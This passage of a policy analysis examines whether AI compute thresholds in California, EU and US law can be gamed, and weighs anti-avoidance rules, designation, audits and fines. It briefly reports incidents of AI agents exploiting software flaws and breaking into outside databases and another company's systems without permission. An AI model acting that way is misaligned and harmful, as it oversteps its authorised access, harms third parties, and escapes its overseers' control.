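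Later developments have weakened one part of Heim and Koessler's case. They recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training was so small, usually about 1 percent of the main run and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also cited estimates, however, that techniques applied after the main run could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Developers have since greatly expanded this later training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the main run. At those rates, reasoning training that began at a tenth of the main run would match it in about five months. Growth that fast can't continue for long, but it was enough to make counting only the main run misleading.

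The gains can be large, as o1's improvement over GPT-4o showed. Epoch AI argues that performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had used o1's additional compute for more pre-training instead. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 percent to 71 percent on a difficult mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as training the underlying model.

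A developer that used these methods to stay under the threshold would still be at a disadvantage, because its rivals can use the same methods on bigger models. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later techniques are worth a factor of 20. The model then performs like one trained the old way with 1.8 × 10^27. A competitor that starts from 10^27 and applies the same techniques still has an elevenfold advantage in compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of the rules published in autumn 2024, observed that the leading language models had consistently been trained with the most compute. A year later, Epoch AI was much more critical of compute as a measure but still expected the most advanced capabilities to appear where developers spend the most on compute.

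A company that needs the best model on the market can't easily keep its training compute below 10^26 operations, while one that sells a cheaper or more specialised model may lose very little by doing so. Developers care mainly about how their models rank against competitors, but lawmakers care about what a model can do, and one trained with a tenth of the leader's compute may still be able to help someone attack a power grid.

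### Gaming or drift

These comparisons show that compute has become a worse guide to capability, but they don't show that anyone was avoiding a rule. Epoch AI has separately estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a larger model released earlier in 2025. Getting more capability from less compute saved OpenAI money, which is enough to explain the choice without any attempt to get under a threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the federal threshold of 10^26 had been gone since January, California's act was not yet law, and both models were probably far above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

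Nobody appears to have documented a developer deliberately gaming an AI training threshold, and writers on the subject mostly fear that it will happen. Brookings reports that some observers expect companies to stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid crossing the $500 million revenue threshold. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) warns that developers "may deliberately optimize AI models to stay below these limits" but gives no example. The clearest example of AI-related gaming is still in hardware, where Nvidia redesigned chips to fit under US export limits.

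This lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers are behaving well. California's act has been in force for less than a year, and a developer that considers itself below the threshold files nothing. Even if the state had every developer's count, it would need planning documents or testimony to show why a particular run stopped at 9.5 × 10^25. AI regulators have no public record that would reveal gaming, whereas the Bank of England published the volume of bank bills during the corset and customs officers could look at Ford's seats.

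The incentives also suggest that there has been little gaming so far. The duties are light, the largest companies have crossed the threshold anyway, and developers already have a financial reason to use the methods that would lower the count. Motive would be easier to infer if a state greatly increased the duties and models then began to cluster just under the threshold.

### Whether the regulator would notice and could respond

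According to Transformer's defence, a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, because it would have a good chance of being caught. This is a fair point about misreporting, but it doesn't apply to avoidance or redesign, in which the company reports nothing false.

California has limited its own ability to respond. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections, removing models below the compute threshold and striking out the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Only the Legislature can now change the threshold, and the Department of Technology advises it yearly. An article in Lawfare suggests that the department may need to count a teacher model's compute to keep distilled models from escaping the act, but concedes that tracing this compute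 may be difficult, especially when the teacher is an openly released model.

On the other hand, a regulator can notice a very capable product without knowing the compute count. If a company released a model that matched the best in the world and claimed to have trained it with 9 × 10^25 operations, customers and outside testers would measure its abilities within days. An unreleased model would be easier to hide, and developers do keep their strongest models to themselves for a time.

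The US government has shown that it can act on a model's capabilities without using a threshold. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. It cited a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *AI #173* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the alleged danger was trivial. The models were still offline on the seventh day. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes how, later that month, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 and approved its early customers one at a time. Neither company could have avoided these restrictions by using less compute in training.

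Interventions like these weaken the premise that regulators can't respond, but they can leave developers unsure what is required. Hashim welcomed the government's willingness to act but criticised it for scrambling without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. Under a fixed rule, such as the speed limit in Schauer's example, people at least know what the limit is. The EU's approach is more orderly, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. The premise therefore fits California fairly well but the EU much less well.

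If California adopts its November proposals, developers would have a stronger reason to escape the law, but escape would also be harder to conceal. An evaluator working inside a company would see the teacher models, the abandoned runs and the emails about the threshold. However, this would only help with companies that the law already covers, because a developer that stayed below the threshold from the beginning would have no evaluator.

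### Which models escape

Gaming by trimming affects runs just above the threshold, which are rarely the most powerful. When Transformer published its defence, it expected new dangers to appear first in the models with the most compute. Regulators would test each new generation, raise the threshold if they found nothing alarming, and catch dangerous capabilities as they emerged. On that view, it matters little if a model at 1.05 × 10^26 avoids the controls, as long as the one at 10^27 doesn't.

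Ball had objected that a threshold covering only the largest companies would add little, because they already took safety seriously and tested their models. He also argued that advanced AI had caused no manifest harm. Both points are less persuasive now than they were in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's act, describes once-hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns", including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Some of the best-known incidents involved OpenAI and Anthropic. Ball sat on the report's advisory group and joined OpenAI in June 2026.

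But this defence has a problem once the largest models can do something dangerous, because smaller ones will eventually be able to do it too, and a fixed threshold will miss them. Transformer explicitly left this question aside because its subject was how to spot such capabilities when they first appear.

Some models from leading companies may already fall below the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reportedly said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. If that is right, California's threshold does not cover most of that year's releases from one of the developers it was plainly written for.

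The statement should be read with caution because Anthropic is describing its own models, without giving a compute total for any of them or explaining how it counted. The counting method matters because a model distilled from a larger one could have a low total under the EU's method but a high one if the count included the compute used to train the larger model. Most of a company's models could also fall below the threshold while its strongest ones exceed it, as would happen if it released one very large model and four small ones. If any of Anthropic's models exceeded 10^26, it would still be a large frontier developer and have to publish a risk framework, though it would not have to publish a transparency report for each smaller model. Nothing in the statement suggests that Anthropic chose the size of its models to avoid the law, and it has a policy reason to publicise the figure because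 it wants lawmakers to lower the threshold.

McCandlish reportedly also cited *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* for the claim that the compute threshold had excluded incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. That claim is unconfirmed. CalMatters and Random Lengths News describe the report's proposals on incident reporting but mention no such finding about compute.

State officials gave another reason at the time, saying that the breach did not meet the act's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that companies must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. The agents had broken into another company's systems, but nobody was hurt. On the state's reading, OpenAI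 would have had no duty to report the breach even if it had trained the models involved with 10^28 operations, so lowering the compute threshold would not have changed this. The November proposals would change it by requiring companies to report any loss of control. They would also cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

The most prominent failure of California's act so far came from its narrow definition of harm, and involved no gaming and possibly no drift. There is good evidence that capable models can fall below the training threshold, but almost none that developers are deliberately pushing them below it. The gaming argument is a reasonable prediction about much stricter laws, particularly those that apply based on compute alone, but it describes current laws poorly.

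### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's main argument for a federal threshold of 10^25 operations is that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. How much protection a lower threshold would provide depends on how fast that happens. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months, halving the compute needed for a given capability each time.

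Progress may now be faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. These figures cover overall capability progress at one company, including gains from larger training runs, so they don't directly measure efficiency. The table below assumes that efficiency gains have sped up in proportion, and shows when a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would fit under each threshold.

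| Assumed pace of efficiency gains | Compute needed halves every | Time until it takes 10^26 | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 16 months | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 1.3 times as fast | 12 months | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 3 times as fast | 5 months | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

Whatever the rate, the lower threshold doubles the time before such a model falls below it. It would also make trimming training runs less attractive to the biggest developers. Under the same model of a developer's choice, a company planning 10^27 operations would cut its run to 10^25 only if that avoided costs of at least about $2.5 billion, compared with $980 million for a cut to 10^26.

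David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs on November 30, 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* paraphrases him as saying that this is about a hundredth of the compute the leading models use. He argued that rules meant for those models would also cover smaller firms and independent developers, which are less able to bear the cost and would fall further behind the large laboratories.

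The arithmetic supports his argument if compute is the only test. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a duty that costs $1 million would add 14 percent to the cost of a run of 10^25 operations and about 0.14 percent to the cost of a run of 10^27. The duty would also affect many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306.

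Anthropic's proposal addresses this with a test of company size, which a start-up that spends $7 million on a training run would fall far short of meeting. If the federal bill keeps that test, Sacks's objection applies much better to the EU's rule, which presumes systemic risk from compute alone.

However, if dangerous models become cheap to train, more of them will come from companies too small for the size test to cover. The proposal would probably cover many of the Claude models that McCandlish described, but it would exempt a start-up that built an equally dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations.

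## Rules that are harder to game, and what they cost

A legislature that wants to keep a compute threshold can add an anti-avoidance rule, which requires officials to disregard arrangements developers make to stay below it. No AI law in force appears to contain such a general rule, although the EU and New York count some linked companies together. The United States has used anti-avoidance rules for decades against people who split up cash deposits and companies that restructure mergers to avoid legal requirements.

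### Cash deposits and mergers

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer with $29,700 could avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on each of three days. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes office, banks don't have to add together deposits from different business days. But the customer would still be guilty of structuring if the purpose was to prevent a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* also covers attempts and anyone who helps, and sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

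The offence of structuring depends on the depositor's purpose, which investigators often inferred from the deposits alone. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined a sample of Internal Revenue Service structuring cases. In 91 percent of the 278 investigations where the source of the money was clear, the owners had earned it legally. Many ran businesses such as restaurants, petrol stations and jewellery shops. In most cases, investigators seized the money before questioning the owner. In 54 cases the owner had a reasonable explanation for the small deposits, and TIGTA mostly found no sign that anyone had looked into it. The Justice Department had encouraged quick seizures, which took less work than drug cases. The Internal Revenue Service largely stopped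 pursuing legally earned money in 2014 and later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for theirs back.

The merger rule is milder, because it makes companies file the notification they avoided and exposes them to civil penalties rather than prison. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *§ 801.90* (2010), officials ignore any device that companies use to avoid filing and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In one of its examples, a buyer wants twenty hardware stores that together cost more than the $50 million threshold. The two sides sign five contracts for $12 million each and complete them on successive days. Officials would treat the contracts as one $60 million purchase.

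Setting a price just below the threshold is lawful, even if the companies do it to avoid filing, because the buyer has bought less. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, contrasts this with Canon's purchase of a medical business from Toshiba. In March 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single nonvoting share, while a company created for the purpose paid a nominal sum for the voting shares. Canon bore all the financial risk from then on but took formal control only in December, after filing. The US authorities sued in 2019, and Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each, a combined total of less than 0.1 percent of the price.

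Officials decide whether a deal's structure is a device for avoiding the filing requirement by asking whether the companies would have chosen it anyway. The FTC, which runs the merger system, says the answer depends heavily on the facts, and its staff decline to advise on particular cases. The staff also withdrew a 2003 opinion that had given companies a clear exemption for special dividends. Companies therefore have to judge their own motives and risk a penalty if officials disagree.

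The rule is hard to apply to deals that achieve much the same result in a form the law doesn't cover. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a maker of AI chips, and hired its chief executive and core engineers. Neither a nonexclusive licence nor hiring requires a merger filing. Two senators suggested that the deal was avoidance. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. Law firms have an interest in this view because they advise companies on such deals, but the past cases HSF Kramer relies on all involved more obvious pretences.

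### A clause for training runs

An equivalent rule for training compute could say:

> The regulator shall disregard any arrangement that lowers a model's computation count if the developer would not have chosen it without the threshold. The regulator shall then count all the computation that the developer, its affiliates and anyone acting with them used to give the model its capabilities, however they labelled it. A developer may train a model with less computation for any reason, including to stay below the threshold. The regulator shall give a binding answer within 30 days to any developer that describes its plans in writing before training starts.

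The clause's first two paragraphs would cover Birch, whose two companies each trained the same model for 6 × 10^25 operations. Without the threshold, they would have had no reason to split the run, so the regulator would add the two parts and count 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The clause would also cover a developer that published its synthetic data solely to exclude it from the count.

The clause would usually not catch distillation. Elm's small model is cheaper to run than its large one, so Elm would probably have distilled the large model anyway. FTC staff drew the same distinction for mergers, where a structure that companies choose for an unrelated tax benefit isn't a device for avoidance, even if it also removes the need to file. Developers have commercial reasons for most of the methods that lower a count, so the clause would mainly catch arrangements with no other use.

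It wouldn't cover Dogwood, which cut its training short and had its model use more compute on each request. Dogwood has no hidden training to add back to the total, and the third paragraph protects the shorter run. Without that paragraph, officials would have to estimate how long Dogwood would have trained without the threshold, and regulate its model based on that estimate.

The last paragraph would reduce the uncertainty that merger lawyers complain about, but the regulator would need engineers who could answer within a month. The experience with cash deposits is also a reason not to let officials infer purpose from the count alone, since a developer with three models at 9 × 10^25 may just have a fixed budget.

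### Official designation

Officials can deal with Dogwood by assessing what its model can do. The EU can designate a model below 10^25 operations whether the developer was gaming the threshold or had become more efficient, so nobody has to prove a motive. The European Commission's *Article 52* also allows designation when the developer should have notified the Commission and didn't.

The EU's rules also allow corrections in the other direction. A developer above 10^25 can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" against the classification along with its notification, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence. Since companies release new models every few months, a wrongly designated model might be obsolete before the Commission reconsiders it.

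Designation makes the law less predictable for developers. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 operations knows the run is below the threshold, but can't know whether the finished model will be capable enough for the Commission to designate it. Designation comes too late for precautions during training. The Commission also has to find the model first, which is hard if the developer uses it only internally.

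The US government went further in June 2026 with an executive order that contains no compute figure. The order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to define which models are covered, according to Mondaq. Because officials haven't set a number, developers can't aim just below it, and the director could change the definition whenever training methods changed. So far developers have little reason to game the definition, because participation is voluntary. Companies that take part give the government access to their models before release, according to CSIS.

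If Congress made such a system compulsory, it would give one official a great deal of discretion. An intelligence agency might refuse, on security grounds, to explain its decisions, which would make them hard to challenge. Developers would also struggle to tell whether they were being treated like their competitors. A compulsory version would need to give developers at least the right to submit arguments, as the EU does, and probably a right to appeal to a court.

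### Revising the threshold

Revising a threshold deals with drift better when the revision is fast. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendation by January 2027. If the Legislature acted on it that year through the ordinary process, the new threshold would take effect in January 2028. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the department reports would take only 4 × 10^25 a year later. With a doubling every 16 months, the slower historical rate, it would take 5.9 × 10^25.

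Regulators can update thresholds faster than legislatures can. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency update its thresholds, and SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power, but legislators removed it. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold itself. US federal agencies normally have to invite comments and then wait 30 days before a new rule takes effect, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that they can sometimes issue an interim rule first and take comments afterwards, as the Commerce Department did with chips in 2023. Courts may strike down a rule if the agency interprets these exceptions too broadly.

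A revised threshold would discourage gaming more if it also covered models that developers had already trained. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt only until the next revision. But a company that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations in good faith could also face duties it hadn't budgeted for. Lawmakers could soften this by giving such companies a year to comply.

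Some researchers would instead set the threshold low from the start, to allow for improvements made after the main training run. These can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. To cover models that could end up performing like one trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have to be between 3.3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. At the lower end, it would also cover many developers whose models pose little danger.

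Others propose counting "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If training methods became twice as efficient, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 10^26. The threshold would then account for improvements in algorithms without new legislation. However, researchers have not agreed on how to measure efficiency, and developers near the threshold would argue for whichever method gave them the lowest figure.

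Regular review doesn't guarantee a good revision. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* says that agencies often treat existing review requirements as a box-ticking exercise. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which all the agencies said that reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. The agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when the law set a clear interval, as California's does.

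### Purpose clauses

A legislature can also state the threshold's purpose in the law. For example, it could write that the compute threshold is meant to identify models capable of catastrophic harm, and that courts should read unclear terms accordingly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that even judges who normally keep strictly to the text would have to follow such an instruction. It also suggests that officials are less likely to treat a proxy as an end in itself if the law identifies it as a proxy.

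Such a clause would help courts interpret the words that California left undefined. If a developer claimed that "original training run" excluded the compute used to generate its training data, a court could ask which reading better identified dangerous models. But a run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations would still fall below the 10^26 threshold, so the clause would do nothing about trimming or redesign. It would be easy to write, though developers might have to wait years for a court to tell them what it means. There is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work.

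### Several tests at once

Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with another test in two ways. Under an "and" rule, the duties apply only if a model meets both tests, as with compute and cost in SB 1047. Under an "or" rule, meeting either test is enough, and the EU effectively has this kind of rule because a model can qualify through its compute or through designation.

Suppose developers release 125 models in a year, of which 25 are dangerous. A compute threshold and a capability test each flag 20 of the dangerous models and 10 of the 100 harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. A developer with a dangerous model can get it below the compute threshold for $2 million by rearranging its training. Getting it below the capability limit would cost $30 million, because the developer would have to make the model less capable.

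| Rule | Dangerous models covered, of 25 | Harmless models covered, of 100 | Cost of escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 20 | 10 | $2 million |
| Capability only | 20 | 10 | $30 million |
| Compute and capability | 16 | 1 | $2 million |
| Compute or capability | 24 | 19 | $32 million |

If compliance costs $10 million, the developer will escape the "and" rule for $2 million, but it will comply with the "or" rule because escaping would cost $32 million. A developer can escape an "and" rule by evading whichever test is cheaper to evade. However, the "or" rule burdens 19 harmless models instead of one. In practice the difference would be smaller than in the table, because compute and capability are related and the two tests would often misclassify the same models.

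The revenue tests in California and New York spare small companies, but they also give a developer with revenue near $500 million another way to avoid the heavier duties. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer above the compute threshold can qualify through either revenue or research spending, so the rules would still cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales if it spent enough on research.

### Companies and capabilities

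Lawmakers could drop the compute threshold and regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties would apply to its teacher models, its distilled models and the ones it uses only internally. Officials wouldn't have to decide which operations belonged to which model.

Trimming would also become much more expensive. A developer that cuts a $70 million training run by 5 percent gives up $3.5 million of computing. One that spends $1.2 billion on research would have to cut $200 million, a sixth of its spending, to reach $1 billion. The developer might try to book research as something else or move it to a company it doesn't formally control, so the law would need definitions of research and control that are hard to stretch. Measuring spending over several years, as bank regulators do with daily averages, would stop a company from moving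 costs across the year-end to stay under the threshold.

A spending test misses dangerous models from small companies and covers large companies whose models are harmless. The extra coverage may be tolerable, since much of the cost of a risk framework is per company anyway. Missing dangerous models becomes more serious as training gets cheaper. Fir, the laboratory that spent $280 million on a training run before it had any revenue, would escape a $1 billion test unless its other research cost at least $720 million.

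Capability tests measure the danger more directly and can find it in a small company's model. They would cover both Alder and Dogwood. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains why they would be hard to use as the only trigger. Testers use different methods and can disagree about the same model. It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one, and users may later draw out abilities that the testers missed. Tests for help with biological weapons also need rare expertise and sometimes secret information. Developers can game test results too.

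If a basic set of tests costs $200,000, about 3 percent of the cost of a run of 10^25 operations, testing all 165 models that forecasters expect above 10^25 by the end of 2028 would cost $33 million, a modest sum for the industry. Heim and Koessler's scheme, in which compute only selects models for testing, would therefore be affordable even with a low threshold. Unless a developer expected its model to fail the tests, it would gain little by gaming the compute count, because it would avoid only the cost of testing.

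### Checking the count

Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, so a regulator could use those records to check the number of operations a developer reports. Cedar trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and reported 9 × 10^25. If it rented Nvidia H100s and they averaged 40 percent of their peak speed, its invoices would show about 84 million chip-hours. To make the invoices fit its false count, Cedar would have to claim that the chips averaged only 30 percent. Because that is possible, the invoices alone wouldn't prove that Cedar lied, and an auditor would also need the training logs.

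Some researchers have suggested also monitoring developers below the threshold, to catch those that split or outsource their training. A law could require a short report from anyone who uses more than 50 million H100-hours on a model, or the equivalent on other chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations. The report would be cheap to prepare, but developers would have to trust the state with commercially sensitive information.

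Chip records are less useful when a developer owns its chips, because no outside company sends it a bill. Developers could also train in countries that don't share records. Researchers have proposed building chips that report their own use, which would help with both problems, but chips already in data centres might lack the feature. None of these records would expose redesign, because Dogwood's figures are accurate.

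Under Illinois's audit rule, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. But a company that wrongly claims to be below the compute threshold won't hire an auditor. A cheaper audit of the compute count alone, for large companies with models above 5 × 10^25 operations, would close most of this gap. There may not yet be enough qualified auditors. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's act, says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

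Employees can report a false count that outsiders would miss. Illinois protects both employees and contractors who report violations. California protects only safety staff, and its legislators removed contractors from the bill. Extending protection to everyone who works on training or pays for computing would cost developers little, although some reports would be mistaken or malicious.

### What a false report is worth

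California prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made reasonably and in good faith, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A developer that hides its true count may not need to make any such statement, because the state doesn't ask for the figure. It would instead violate the act by failing to publish the required documents.

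Suppose a developer avoids a compliance cost of K by lying. If it is caught, with probability p, it pays a fine of F and has to comply after all. Lying is then profitable on average when

p < K / (K + F).

The table shows how likely detection must be to make lying unprofitable. It assumes a single violation, the maximum fine, and a one-to-one exchange rate between dollars and euros.

| Cost avoided by lying | California, large developer ($1 million fine) | EU, small company (€15 million fine) | EU, company with €10 billion turnover (€300 million fine) |
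|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 17% | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 1 million | 50% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 91% | 40% | 3% |
| 100 million | 99% | 87% | 25% |

At the modest costs California's act now imposes, its fine could deter a large developer that expected a fair chance of detection. The fine would have almost no effect if the state could delay a release that earned $100 million a month. The original maximum of $10 million would have deterred much more. With $1 million at stake, lying would have stopped paying at a 9 percent chance of detection, instead of 50 percent under the current fine. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million faces no fine under the act, so by the formula it has no financial reason to be honest.

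These figures exaggerate the temptation somewhat. Hiding a model could involve several violations, each with its own fine, and a company caught lying might lose customers or face claims from investors. But courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, which increases the temptation.

Better records and larger fines can partly replace each other. If officials catch one false report in ten, the fine must be nine times the avoided cost to remove the expected profit from lying, or $90 million for a cost of $10 million. If they catch half, a fine of $10 million is enough. Raising the fine costs the state little, but a very large one could ruin a small company that made an honest mistake in its count. Better records impose a cost on every developer near the threshold, including those that tell the truth.
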